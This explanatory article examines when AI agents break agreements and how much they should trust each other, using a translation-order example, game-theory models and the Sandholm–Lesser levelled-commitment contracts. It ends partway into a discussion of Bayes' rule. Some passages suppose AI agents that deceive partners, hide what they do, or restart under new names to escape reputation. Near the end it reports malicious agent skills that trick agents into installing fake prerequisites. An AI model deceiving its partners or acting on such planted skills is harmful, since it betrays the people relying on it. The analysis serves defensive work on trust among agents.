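# When AI agents break agreements, and how much they should trust one another

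## What counts as breaking an agreement, and what counts as trust?

People, firms and computer programs that work together agree on what each will do, and some break those agreements. Economists and sociologists have long studied this problem in trade and lending. It now arises for AI agents too, especially language-model agents, which are large language models that act on their own by sending messages, using software tools or making moves in a game. Any agent that deals with others has to judge how likely they are to keep an agreement, how much harm a breach would do, and how far to rely on them without checking.

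Suppose a shop's buying agent orders translations of 1,000 product descriptions from another company's selling agent for $100, due before delivery. Good translations are worth $150 to the shop, so it gains $50 if they arrive as described and loses $100 if they are worthless. Nobody on the shop's staff can judge the files at a glance, but the shop can pay a translator to read them. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) describes payment and delivery as a loop in which each side waits for the other, so one agent must start by acting unconditionally. Here the buyer does so by paying before delivery.

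### Promises and what stands behind them

An agreement is an understanding between agents about what each will do, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Burgess distinguishes it from a promise, which is one-sided, so the seller may promise delivery without the buyer owing anything in return. He defines a contract as a set of promises in both directions that every party has accepted. He also says an agent can promise only its own conduct. For example, the selling agent can promise to send the Finnish texts to a third agent, but not that the third agent will translate them.

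A promise is cheap talk if making it takes nothing from the promiser and breaking it carries no penalty. "Delivery within the hour", from a seller nobody can trace, is cheap talk even if the delivery arrives on time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that reneging is either impossible or leaves one worse off. The commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. A seller that will lose a $200 deposit if it fails to deliver has made a commitment, but the deposit reassures nobody if the seller keeps it secret. A persuasive seller with no deposit has made no commitment, even if many buyers trust it enough to pay.

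An agreement can also hold without an outsider to enforce it, if each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Such an agreement is self-enforcing. If the shop orders translations every week, the seller may earn more from future orders than from one theft, and it will deliver for that reason alone. The agreement stops being self-enforcing once the seller learns that the shop is about to close.

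When someone is prepared to penalise a breach, the strength of enforcement depends on how likely they are to hold the offender liable and how much the offender loses as a result. Regulation is enforcement by a public authority.

### Defection, and failures that look like it

To defect (or to breach, or renege) is knowingly not to do what one agreed to do. Say that 200 of the 1,000 files arrive unusable. The seller defected if it sent junk to save on computing, but not if a fault in its software scrambled good translations, or if it lacked the capacity for an order it accepted in good faith. Nor did it defect if the shop wanted Brazilian Portuguese and the seller understood European Portuguese, because both sides did what they thought they had agreed to do.

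Over-promising is a borderline case because, as Burgess notes, an agent may promise 100 seats to 150 passengers by accident or on purpose. A seller has defected if it accepted an order knowing it could never fill it, but not if it miscounted.

Changing the terms is not a breach either if both sides agree to the change. If the shop agreed yesterday to take 800 files at a lower price, the seller owes 800. But a seller that takes the money and then announces new terms without the shop's agreement has broken the original ones. Hammond and colleagues want researchers to build agents that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change, because very rigid commitments also carry risks.

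The buyer often cannot tell which of these things happened, for two reasons. First, it may not know what it received. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online buyer who cannot easily distinguish advertised goods from fakes. Goeschl and Jarke point to long-distance trade, health care and car repair, where the customer stays uninformed unless they spend time or money to learn whether the other party did what it agreed to do, which is called checking, or monitoring. Second, even a buyer that has read every file knows only that 200 are bad, and not whether the seller defected or made an error, because that depends on what the seller knew and intended.

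A buyer that punishes every failure will punish honest sellers too, but accepting every excuse gives dishonest sellers a reason to claim that their failures were mistakes. Perret and colleagues illustrate the harm that punishing every failure can do with two agents that both play tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. One accidental defection is enough to end their mutual cooperation.

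### Benign, opportunistic and malicious agents

Agents also differ in what would lead them to defect. Suppose the seller can save $60 by sending junk.

A benign agent keeps its agreements even when it would gain by breaking them. An opportunistic agent breaks an agreement when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose it expects to gain more than $50 but less than $70 by sending junk, and the penalty is $100. If it has a 50 per cent chance of having to pay, the expected penalty is $50 and it sends junk. If the chance rises to 70 per cent, the expected penalty is $70 and it delivers. A malicious agent enters an agreement to exploit or harm its partner, perhaps by collecting payments for nothing or planting harmful code in the files, and the available penalties do not deter it.

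These labels describe how an agent behaves in a particular setting, not a fixed nature. An opportunistic seller that faces the 70 per cent chance behaves exactly like a benign one on every order until somebody offers it a contract on which cheating saves $6,000, so a clean record on small orders is rather weak evidence about large ones. The same agent might also be scrupulous with regular customers and opportunistic with strangers, and an operator may suddenly change its behaviour by rewriting its instructions.

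### Two games: the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of an agreement that both parties would like to see kept but each would like to break. In this example, the buyer and seller must act at the same moment, without seeing what the other does. The buyer cooperates by sending real money and the seller by sending real translations, and either one defects by sending something worthless. The first number in each cell is the buyer's payoff and the second is the seller's.

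| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Buyer defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the seller cooperates, the buyer gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the seller defects, the buyer gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives the buyer more either way, and the same is true for the seller, so two self-interested agents end with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Promising beforehand to cooperate changes nothing if the promise is cheap talk. The problem arises because temptation (5) is higher than reward (3), reward is higher than punishment (1), and punishment is higher than the "sucker's payoff" (0). If the temptation falls from 5 to 2, the game becomes what Perret and colleagues, like other game theorists, call a Stag Hunt. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate then does best by cooperating too, so an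 agreement to cooperate is self-enforcing.

In the trust game one player moves first, as the buyer does in the translation deal, and only the second player has the chance to exploit the other. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) reports a version run as an investment experiment. Both players started with $10. The first decided how much to send to an anonymous second player, the experimenters tripled that sum, and the second player decided how much to send back. A selfish second player would return nothing, so a first player who expected selfishness would send nothing. According to EconPort's handbook page on the experiment, also titled *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 first players sent money, and the average over all 32 was $5.16. They got back $4.56 on average. Returns varied widely. Of the 28 second players whose partners had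 sent more than $1, 12 returned at most $1 and another 12 returned more than their partners had sent. A further group of players saw a summary of these results before they played. First players in that group sent hardly more, $5.36 on average, but got back $6.46.

Berg and colleagues designed the experiment to exclude reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment, so none of these explains why people sent money. Profit does not explain it well either. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, quote a survey of later experiments that found the return to trusting was fairly reliably about zero. They mention kindness and internalised norms as possible motives. This makes the sum sent a doubtful measure of trust, because a generous player who expects nothing back also sends money. Perret and colleagues also object that such experiments equate trusting with cooperating,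 so they cannot show whether trust causes cooperation.

The contract game has the same order of moves. One agent decides whether to enter an agreement, and the other then decides whether to keep it.

### Three accounts of trust

The social scientist Diego Gambetta defined trust in 1988 as a probability. On his account, we trust someone when we think it likely enough that they will do something beneficial to us, or at least harmless, for us to consider cooperating with them. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object that a single number leaves out the beliefs behind it, which matter for deciding what to do next. An honest but overloaded seller and an able but unscrupulous one may each have an 80 per cent chance of delivering, but a smaller order would help with the first and a deposit with the second. They also concede to the economist Oliver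 Williamson, who wanted to drop the word "trust" from economics, that it would be redundant if trust were only a probability. Robbins (2016) likewise treats trust as a belief, in this case about a particular person's trustworthiness in a particular matter, and explicitly excludes risk-taking from the definition.

For the sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, trust is something one does. A person who places trust puts resources at another's disposal, ends up better off if the other proves trustworthy, and ends up worse off if not. His example is a London merchant banker who had £200,000 paid to an Amsterdam shipyard within minutes of a Norwegian shipowner's telephone call, with no paper signed. Coleman compares this to placing a bet. Let *P* be the probability that the other party is trustworthy, *G* the gain if it is, and *L* the loss if it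 is not. Trusting yields *P* × *G* − (1 − *P*) × *L* on average, which is positive when

*P* / (1 − *P*) > *L* / *G*.

For the buying agent, *L*/*G* is 100/50, or 2, so it should pay only if it puts the chance of delivery above two thirds. The rule assumes an agent that neither seeks nor avoids risk for its own sake. If the probability is 80 per cent, the agent can expect to gain 0.8 × $50 − 0.2 × $100, or $20, by paying rather than not ordering. This expected gain is the value of trust, measured against staying out or, where that is the alternative, checking everything. Coleman observes that *P* is often the least certain of the three quantities, which is why bankers put so much effort into getting information.

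The third account treats trust as doing without some calculation or checking. According to Perret and colleagues, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that trust spares people the work of calculating every way an interaction might turn out. Castelfranchi and Falcone also describe a strict form of trust that is opposed to monitoring. In everyday terms, if I trust you, I do not have to keep checking on you. Burgess treats this as a matter of degree, in that the less trustworthy an agent seems, the more often its partner will sample what it does. *Trust and control* argues that control, such as monitoring, displaces trust in the partner but adds to the wider confidence needed to rely on the partner's action. For example, a shop that would never pay an unknown seller outright might pay one whose files have to pass a test.

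The translation deal shows how far apart the three can be. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the seller will deliver. The buyer considers delivery more likely than not, but those odds are only 1.5 to 1 and it needs 2 to 1, so it does not pay. If a deadline then makes the translations worth $200 to the shop, the buyer's gain rises to $100 and it needs only even odds. It now decides to trust the seller and pays, though its opinion of the seller has not improved.

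Suppose instead that the buyer pays at 80 per cent and then has a translator read all 1,000 files. It trusted the seller by Coleman's test but not by Luhmann's. Conversely, on a $2 order, reading the files would cost more than the files themselves, so the buyer skips the check even if it thinks the seller is as likely to break the agreement as to keep it. This looks like trust, although the buyer has no good opinion of the seller. Perret and colleagues avoid much of this problem by counting as trust only the checking that an agent gives up after watching its partner cooperate for a while.

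Part of the disagreement comes from different starting questions. *Risk and Trust* places Coleman among the writers who asked how people manage to cooperate against their immediate interest, and Luhmann among those who wanted to explain modern societies. For agents that make agreements, the workable core of trust is relying on a partner that could defect. An agent shows trust by entering an agreement without a guarantee or by checking its partner less. The probability that the partner will deliver is a separate estimate that may justify either choice. Observers can see this behavior from outside, which matters because, as Perret and colleagues point out, the internal states of language-model agents, like those of people, may not be open to inspection in any form that an observer could interpret.

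### Why the question arises for AI agents

An AI agent's partner has fewer grounds for trust than a person's partner usually has. Hammond and colleagues note that people can easily copy, create and destroy software agents, and can deploy them remotely. Such agents may also be able to persuade, deceive and hide what they are doing. Their report concludes that, by default, AI agents may earn little trust from people or from one another.

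In the translation deal, the seller has reason to stay honest mostly because cheating could lose it the next order, hurt its reputation, or lead to a claim for damages. An operator can avoid the first two consequences by deleting the selling agent after it has taken the $100 and restarting it under a new name. The operator also avoids the claim unless the buyer can find out who the operator is. Copying the agent makes the problem worse, because a hundred copies can each collect a payment before the first complaint appears. The buyer can't simply rely on reviews either. Perret and colleagues warn that language models can automatically produce plausible fake reviews, so information about reputation also needs checking.

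Hammond and colleagues suggest that an AI system could credibly commit to erasing a customer's private data. This would be an advantage over people, who cannot reliably forget what they have seen. But the same ability to make binding commitments can also make threats believable.

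## When does it pay an agent to break an agreement?

An opportunistic agent may keep an agreement because a court or another enforcer would punish a breach, or because its partner would refuse to cooperate again. Simple games show how large and how certain either penalty has to be to deter the agent.

### The contract game

*More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001) models a deal that a court may enforce. In the translation deal, the first agent is the buyer. If the buyer stays out, both sides get 0, and if it enters and the seller performs, each gets 1. If the seller breaches, the dispute goes to court, which holds the seller liable with probability *p*.

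A liable seller must leave the buyer as well off as if the seller had performed, so the buyer still gets 1. The seller also pays the cost of the trial, *c*, and ends with 1 − *c*. If the seller escapes liability, it gains an extra *b*, while the buyer loses *a*, which includes the buyer's own legal costs. The table gives the payoffs for *a* = 1, *b* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.5.

| What happens | Buyer | Seller |
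|---|---|---|
| Buyer stays out | 0 | 0 |
| Seller performs | 1 | 1 |
| Seller breaches and is liable | 1 | 1 − *c* = 0.5 |
| Seller breaches and escapes | −*a* = −1 | 1 + *b* = 2.5 |

By performing, the seller gets 1 for certain. By breaching, it gets *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 + *b*) on average, which is the same as 1 + (1 − *p*)*b* − *pc*. Breach therefore pays when (1 − *p*)*b* is larger than *pc*, or

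*p* < *b* / (*b* + *c*).

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 1.5/2, or 0.75. If the chance of liability is 0.6, breaching earns the seller 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.3 on average, so an opportunist breaches. If the chance is 0.8, breaching earns 0.9 on average, so the opportunist performs.

The threshold is high because the court takes back what the seller gained and adds only the cost of the trial. If that cost were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the chance of liability would have to reach 94 per cent before an opportunist performed. The formula does not include the buyer's loss, *a*, so an opportunist is as willing to commit a breach that ruins the buyer as one that barely hurts it. The decision also depends on the seller's own estimate of *p*. A seller that puts the chance at 0.6 when it is 0.8 will breach and, on average, lose by doing so.

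The buyer's loss does affect whether the buyer enters. A buyer that knows the seller is an opportunist, and expects a breach, gets *p* − (1 − *p*)*a* on average by entering. That is positive when *p* is above *a*/(1 + *a*), which is 0.5 here. When *p* is between 0.5 and 0.75, the buyer enters although it expects a breach, because the court will compensate it often enough. This is wasteful, since performance yields 2 in total and a breach yields 1.5 whether or not the seller escapes. Bohnet and colleagues assume throughout that *b* is smaller than 1 + *a*, so a breach always destroys some value. They then examine how each level of enforcement changes the share of honest agents.

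The threshold applies only to opportunists. In the model, an honest agent suffers a psychological loss larger than *b* if it breaches, so it keeps the agreement even if *p* is zero. A malicious agent breaches even if *p* is close to one.

### Agreements with no court behind them

If no court will ever hold the seller liable, an opportunistic seller always breaches in a single deal, and a buyer that foresees this doesn't make the deal. Repeated dealings can change that. Suppose the two agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma from the translation deal, with its temptation (*T*) of 5, reward (*R*) of 3 and punishment (*P*) of 1. Each follows a rule called grim trigger, which is to cooperate until its partner defects and then defect for ever.

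An agent that breaks faith gains *T* − *R*, or 2, at once. It then loses *R* − *P*, also 2, in every later round. How much those later losses matter depends on the discount factor, *δ*, which is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth today. A factor of 0.9 may mean that the agent is slightly impatient, or that there is a 10 per cent chance of no next round, or some mixture of the two. The later losses add up to *δ*(*R* − *P*)/(1 − *δ*) in today's terms. The agent keeps faith if this is at least as large as the immediate gain, which works out as

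*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

For payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the required factor is 2/4, or 0.5. At a factor of 0.6, the later losses are worth 3, which is more than the gain of 2 from defecting. At 0.4, they are worth only about 1.3, so the agent defects.

This calculation assumes that the partner notices every breach. Suppose it notices each one only with probability *q*, perhaps because junk translations look much like good ones, and that an unnoticed breach leaves the relationship as it was. The expected later loss shrinks in proportion to *q*, and the condition becomes

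*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *R* + *q*(*R* − *P*)).

If the partner notices half of all breaches, the required factor is 2/(2 + 0.5 × 2), or two thirds. An agent whose factor is 0.6 would keep the agreement if the partner noticed every breach, but here it defects. An agent that meets the required factor also gains nothing by cheating every round until the partner notices.

If the partner also wrongly sees a breach in one honest round out of ten, the required factor rises from 0.67 to about 0.77. An honest agent will then eventually lose the relationship anyway, so it has less to protect by staying honest.

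Permanent retaliation makes such mistakes very damaging, and it is harsher than necessary. With these payoffs and perfect detection, one round of mutual defection followed by a fresh start deters only an agent that does not discount the future at all, because the agent gains 2 now and loses 2 a round later. Two rounds of retaliation work if the discount factor is at least 0.62, and three rounds work if it is at least 0.54. Agents that suspend cooperation for three rounds therefore deter defection nearly as well as agents that never forgive, and they can recover from an accident.

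Agents also might not carry out the threat to retaliate. An agent does better to retaliate if its partner is going to defect, but both would do better still if they agreed to forget the breach and went back to 3 each. An agent that expects its partner to see this and forgive it at once has little reason to keep the agreement.

### Last rounds, large orders and easy exits

Repetition protects an agreement only while the agents have enough to lose in future. Suppose two opportunists both know that their ninth order will be the last. Neither can retaliate after it, so both defect on it. Since both know this will happen whatever they do on the eighth order, cooperating on the eighth brings no later benefit, and they defect on that one too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier order, so two agents that follow it never cooperate.

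People do not reason all the way back from a known last round. In one session of an experiment by Bohnet and colleagues, eight fixed pairs played a version of the contract game for nine rounds, a number they knew in advance. The chance of liability was 0.5 in the first three rounds and 0.1 after that. Both were well below the threshold of about 0.77 for these payoffs, so a second player who cared only about money would have breached in a one-round game. Over the first eight rounds, the first players entered 57 contracts, and their partners breached 3 of them. All eight pairs completed the deal in round eight, but no first player entered a contract in round nine.

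The theory's prediction therefore held only in the last round, at least for this one small group. Cooperation ended because the first players expected a breach and did not enter contracts, so nobody learned whether their partners would have performed. Cooperation did not collapse in the sessions where players met a new partner each round and so had no relationship to end. In those sessions, second players performed 77 per cent of the contracts entered in the last round, although breaching would have paid more. That was the highest rate since the chance of liability had fallen to 0.1.

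Even a chance that the relationship will end can make it worthwhile to break an agreement. If a seller values next week's money at 95 per cent of this week's, but thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its operator will retire it before the next order, its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48. That is too low for the seller to gain by keeping the agreement, even if the buyer notices every breach.

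A sudden rise in stakes increases the immediate gain from breaking an agreement without changing the value of future trade. Consider a seller with a discount factor of 0.9 and a buyer that notices every breach. Cheating on an ordinary order gains the seller 2 but loses it future trade worth 18 today. If one order is ten times the usual size, cheating on it gains 20, so the seller defects. Cheating is profitable only on orders more than nine times the usual size, or more than four and a half times if the buyer notices only half of all breaches.

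A large order gives the seller a reason to cheat only when it is large relative to the future orders the seller would lose. If all future orders were ten times as large too, the seller would have ten times as much to lose and would keep the agreement as before. The buyer can therefore protect itself by splitting an unusually large order into ordinary ones and checking each delivery before paying for the next.

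The same thing happens when a court can enforce the deal. If the gain from an unpunished breach, *b*, rises from 1.5 to 4.5 and the cost of liability stays at 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.9. It would have stayed at 0.75 if the cost had also tripled. A fixed deposit that deters cheating on small orders may therefore fail to deter it on a large one. Some agents plan for this and behave well on small orders to win a large one.

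Retaliation is a weaker deterrent when a seller can easily replace the partner it loses. Suppose the buyer notices half of all breaches, and a seller that is caught has a 50 per cent chance of starting again at once with a new customer who doesn't know its history. Then only a quarter of the seller's breaches have lasting consequences, and the required discount factor rises from two thirds to 0.8. If the seller can always start again under a new name, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Making newcomers wait for full-sized orders restores some of the deterrent, but honest newcomers have to wait too.

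### When a breach leaves nobody worse off

The breaches described so far hurt the partner or left the pair worse off overall, but economists who study law have long argued that some breaches do neither. They call a breach efficient if the party that breaks the contract gains enough to compensate the other side in full and still be better off.

Suppose good translations cost the seller $60 to produce. If it delivers them to the shop for $100, it earns $40, and the shop gains $50 because it values them at $150. Before the seller starts work, a publisher offers it $190 for a job of the same size and cost, and it has time for only one job. If it takes the publisher's job, returns the shop's $100 and pays the shop $50 in damages, it earns $80 instead of $40. The shop gains $50 either way, and the publisher gets work that it values more than the shop valued the translations.

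Lawyers call the $50 expectation damages, a sum that leaves the victim as well off as if the agreement had been kept. It is useful because the seller then gains by leaving only if the publisher offers more than $150, which is what the work is worth to the shop. With a refund but no damages, the seller would leave for any offer above $100, even from a customer who valued the work less than the shop did. With a penalty of $120, the seller would turn down anything below $220, including the publisher's $190.

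The usual practical objection is that courts rarely compensate victims in full. If the shop can prove only $20 of its loss, the seller leaves for any offer above $120. A customer who values the work at $130 could then take it from a shop that values it at $150, leaving the shop $30 worse off. Legal fees can also use up the gain. The seller can do the calculation in advance only if it knows roughly what the work is worth to the shop.

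Moral critics object to breaking a promise even when the promiser pays full compensation. They argue that a promise gives the other party a right to performance, and that the promiser may not substitute money. The expectation rule in effect gives the promiser that choice. *A Critique of the Efficient Performance Hypothesis* describes the argument of the legal scholar Richard Brooks, who compares the choice to a call option, a financial contract that lets its holder decide whether a trade goes ahead.

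Defenders answer that the parties would want this rule because it increases the profit they can share. Daniel Markovits and Alan Schwartz go further and argue that the critics have misread the contract. If the seller promised either to deliver or to pay, then paying keeps the promise and there is no breach. Shiffrin (2012), in *Must I Mean What You Think I Should Have Said?*, is not persuaded by this reading. Whether the seller in the example has defected depends on which reading is right, and that seems hard to settle when the contract has no term about it.

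Ordinary people care about why someone wants to leave a contract, as well as about the money. Maria Bigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in which one party wanted to cancel a contract and needed the other's consent. Cancelling always raised their joint earnings by the same amount. People were more willing to negotiate with a partner who wanted to avoid a loss than with one who had found a better deal, and they demanded a larger share of the gain when they released a partner who had found a better deal. This suggests that an agent which treats every contract as a choice between performing and paying damages may find people unwilling to deal with it again, though it does not show that efficient breach is wrong.

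### Contracts that set a price for leaving

Two parties can avoid arguing over what they meant by writing the option to leave into their agreement. *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1996) proposed this for software agents. The contract states the work, the price and a penalty for each side. Either agent may leave at any time by paying its penalty to the other, which frees both from the contract. An agent that does this has not defected, because its partner granted it the right to leave. The commitment is called "levelled" because the penalties set its strength, from no commitment when they are zero to a fully binding contract when they are very high.

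The alternative is to list in advance every event that would release a party, such as a machine failure or a better offer. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, point out that the list quickly becomes unmanageable because events can combine, and that an agent may lie about an event only it can observe. With a price for leaving, a seller pays the same whether its server failed or it found a richer customer, so the buyer doesn't have to verify the reason.

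One of their examples shows how letting each side leave for a penalty can make a deal possible. A buyer expects to find the work elsewhere at a price between 0 and 100, with every price equally likely, so it will not agree to a binding price above 50. A seller expects another customer to offer between 0 and 110, so it will not accept a binding price below 55. No binding contract suits both. Suppose instead that they agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty for leaving of 30 for the buyer and 20 for the seller, and that the seller has to announce first whether it is leaving. Counting penalties paid and received, the buyer then pays about 46 on average, compared with 50 without a contract, and the seller gets about 62, compared with 55. Both gain because each can leave if it gets a very good outside offer and still has the contract to fall back on if it doesn't.

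Letting an agent leave for a penalty can also improve a deal that would have worked anyway. Suppose the seller's outside offers average 40, the buyer's outside prices again range evenly from 0 to 100, and they have agreed on a binding price of 45. They could instead set the price at 46 and let the buyer leave for a penalty of 6, while the seller stays bound. The seller gets 46 if the buyer stays. If the buyer leaves, the seller gets the 6 plus an outside offer averaging 40, so it is better off by 1 on average either way. The buyer pays 1 more if it stays, but it leaves whenever it finds a price below 40, and its average cost falls from 45 to 38.

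Sandholm and Lesser prove that any binding contract can be improved in this way if the buyer has some chance of finding a price below the seller's average outside offer and the seller's offers have an upper limit. The mirror-image condition also suffices when the seller is the one that may leave. If neither side can ever find an alternative that good, the right to leave adds nothing.

These gains are averages, and a particular exit may still do more harm than good. In the example with a price of 52.5, suppose the buyer finds the work elsewhere for 10. It saves 12.5 by leaving, even after paying its 30. If the seller then finds no other customer, it gets only the 30, which leaves it 22.5 worse off than if the buyer had stayed. A court awarding full expectation damages would have made the buyer pay more.

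The opposite failure is keeping a contract that both sides would be better off without. Suppose the seller has an outside offer of 80. If it leaves and pays the penalty of 20, it keeps 60, which is more than the contract price of 52.5. But there is a 22.5 per cent chance that the buyer will leave, in which case the seller can take the 80 and also collect a penalty of 30. Waiting is worth about 65 on average, so the seller stays. If the buyer's best outside price is 70, the buyer stays too, and the contract goes ahead. Had the seller left, it would have had 60 instead of 52.5. The buyer would have paid 70 elsewhere but received the penalty of 20, for a net price of 50 instead of 52.5. Sandholm and Lesser concede that this reluctance to leave keeps some bad contracts in force, but they prove that levelled commitment still gives both sides the advantages described above when agents calculate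 in this way.

The results also depend on the agents judging their prospects correctly. An agent with mistaken beliefs about future offers may sign a contract that loses it money. If only one side's future is uncertain, the error hurts only the agent that makes it. If both are uncertain, an agent may also have to guess what its partner believes. Agents that can leave for a small penalty may also cancel and remake the same contracts repeatedly, so Sandholm and Lesser suggest penalties that rise with time. They report that Mitsubishi applied levelled commitment to an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

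All this assumes that an agent that leaves pays what it owes. If the seller can disappear and the buyer has only a 50% chance of collecting the 20, leaving costs the seller 10 on average, so it will leave far too often. A deposit paid in advance solves that problem, but it does nothing about a seller that breaks the agreement secretly, by taking the full price and sending junk files in the hope that nobody reads them.

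## How does the share of malicious agents change the risk of trusting?

A buyer that picks a seller from an open marketplace usually can't tell whether the seller is benign, opportunistic or malicious, but it may know roughly how common each kind is. Those shares, together with the strength of enforcement, determine whether paying an unknown seller is worth the risk.

### The contract game with three kinds of seller

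In Bohnet and colleagues' contract game, the seller is either honest or interested only in money, and the buyer can see which. Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the buyer can see this perfectly is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that a share *g* of sellers is benign, a share *o* is opportunistic and a share *m* is malicious, and that the buyer knows these shares but not which type of seller it has drawn. The malicious type and the formulas that follow from it are additions to the original game.

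Benign sellers never breach and malicious sellers always do. Opportunists breach if the chance of liability, *p*, is below the breach threshold, which is 0.75 for the payoffs used before (*a* = 1, *b* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.5). The chance that a randomly drawn seller breaches, *D*, is therefore *m* + *o* when *p* is below the threshold and *m* when *p* is above it.

With the buyer's payoffs unchanged, entering is worth on average

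*V* = (1 − *D*) + *D*[*p* − (1 − *p*)*a*],

which simplifies to

*V* = 1 − *D*(1 + *a*)(1 − *p*).

Staying out is worth 0, so *V* is the value of trust. *V* = 1 − *D*(1 − *p*)(1 + *a*), where *D*(1 − *p*) is the chance of a breach without compensation and 1 + *a* is how much worse such a breach is for the buyer than performance.

In a population of sellers that is 30 per cent benign, 60 per cent opportunistic and 10 per cent malicious, seven in ten breach when *p* is 0.3. *V* is then 1 − 0.7 × 2 × 0.7, or 0.02, so the buyer does barely better than by not trading. When *p* is 0.6, the same seven in ten breach, but *V* is 0.44. When *p* is 0.8, only the malicious 10 per cent breach, and *V* is 0.96.

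Stronger enforcement helps the buyer by compensating victims more often and by deterring opportunists from breaching. As *p* rises from 0.3 to 0.6, no seller behaves any better, and the whole gain of 0.42 in *V* comes from more frequent compensation. From 0.6 to 0.8, more frequent compensation alone would raise *V* from 0.44 to 0.72. Deterrence adds another 0.24, because opportunists now do better by performing than by breaching. *V* jumps from 0.65 to 0.95 as *p* passes 0.75 because every opportunist in the model has the same gain from breaching and the same cost of liability, so they all switch at once. Real opportunists differ, so the rise would be more gradual.

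The effect of the malicious share depends on whether the buyer is above or below the threshold. Below it, opportunists and malicious sellers act the same way, so if 10 per cent of all sellers turned from opportunistic to malicious, *V* at *p* = 0.6 would stay at 0.44. Above it, the opportunists drop out of the formula, and the malicious share is the only share the buyer needs to know.

### Sellers that no court can reach

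So far the court has been as likely to catch a malicious seller as any other. That is generous, because a seller that sets out to cheat can plan its disappearance before it takes the first payment. Suppose that courts never catch malicious sellers, so that their victims never get compensation. While opportunists still breach, entering is then worth

*V* = 1 − *m*(1 + *a*) − *o*(1 + *a*)(1 − *p*),

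and above the threshold the last term disappears.

| Chance of liability for other sellers | Share of sellers that breach | *V* if courts can reach malicious sellers | *V* if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

With weak enforcement, the change makes the buyer stay out. With strong enforcement, the buyer still enters but can now expect at most 0.80, even if the court catches every opportunist who breaches. This maximum is 1 − *m*(1 + *a*), which falls to zero when *m* is 1/(1 + *a*). If the malicious share is higher than that, the buyer should expect to lose by trusting blindly, however strong the enforcement against everyone else. The buyer then has to check, find a better way of choosing partners, or put less at risk.

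The limit on the share of malicious partners is one half when *a* is 1. In the translation deal, the buyer risks $100 to gain $50, so *a* is 2 and the limit is one third. This is equivalent to Coleman's rule that the chance of the partner keeping the deal must be above two thirds. If a buyer gives its partner access to a bank account and could lose 99 times what it hopes to gain, the limit is one malicious partner in a hundred.

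Treating *a* as the same for every breach also understates the risk from malicious sellers. An opportunist sends junk because junk is cheap, and has no reason to do more damage, but a malicious seller may choose the most harmful breach available. Suppose an opportunist's junk costs the buyer 1, but a malicious seller's files contain hidden code that costs the buyer 20. At *p* = 0.8, with malicious sellers out of reach, *V* is 1 − 0.1 × 21, or −1.1. The limit on the malicious share falls from 50 per cent to a little under 5 per cent.

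### A few agents can make many of the offers

The *m* in these formulas is the chance that the buyer's next partner is malicious, which can be much higher than the share of malicious agents in the population. Suppose that 5 agents in 100 are malicious and that each makes ten times as many offers as each other agent. Malicious agents then make 50 of every 145 offers, or about 34 per cent. If no court can reach them and everyone else performs, a buyer that accepts offers at random can expect 0.31 (with *a* = 1), rather than the 0.90 it could expect if *m* were 0.05. If each malicious agent made nineteen times as many offers as each other agent, half of all offers would come from malicious agents and *V* would be zero.

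Malicious sellers have several reasons to make more offers than honest ones. A seller that sends junk can accept any number of orders because it doesn't need computing time to translate each one. It also has to keep finding new customers if its victims recognise it, whereas a good seller fills much of its time with returning customers. Finally, an operator can run many copies of the same agent.

A few malicious operations can supply a sizeable share of the add-ons offered to AI agents. One kind of add-on, a skill, is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows using its owner's access to files, passwords and the internet. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, February 2026) reported that the security company Koi had examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the agent OpenClaw, and judged 341 to be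 malicious. Of these, 335 seemed to come from one campaign, so it appears that at most seven operations supplied 12 per cent of the skills on ClawHub.

Other counts show the same concentration. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied two other marketplaces and traced 54 per cent of the confirmed malicious skills to a single actor, who used a template to imitate well-known brands. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes bad actors who upload many malicious skills at a time and republish the same one under new author names. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 607 of 703 malicious skills used the same trick of making the user or agent install a fake prerequisite first.

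Buyers can reduce the share of their orders that goes to malicious sellers by returning to sellers that have treated them well. If a buyer in the example gives 80 per cent of its orders to regular sellers that really are benign and the rest to random offers, malicious sellers get about 7 per cent of its orders instead of 34. A newcomer has no regular sellers, so malicious sellers get the full 34 per cent of its orders.

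### What a seller's record can reveal

A buyer that has dealt with a seller before, or can see how others fared, should revise its estimate of the odds that the seller is malicious. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the observed delivery is from a malicious seller than from a non-malicious one.

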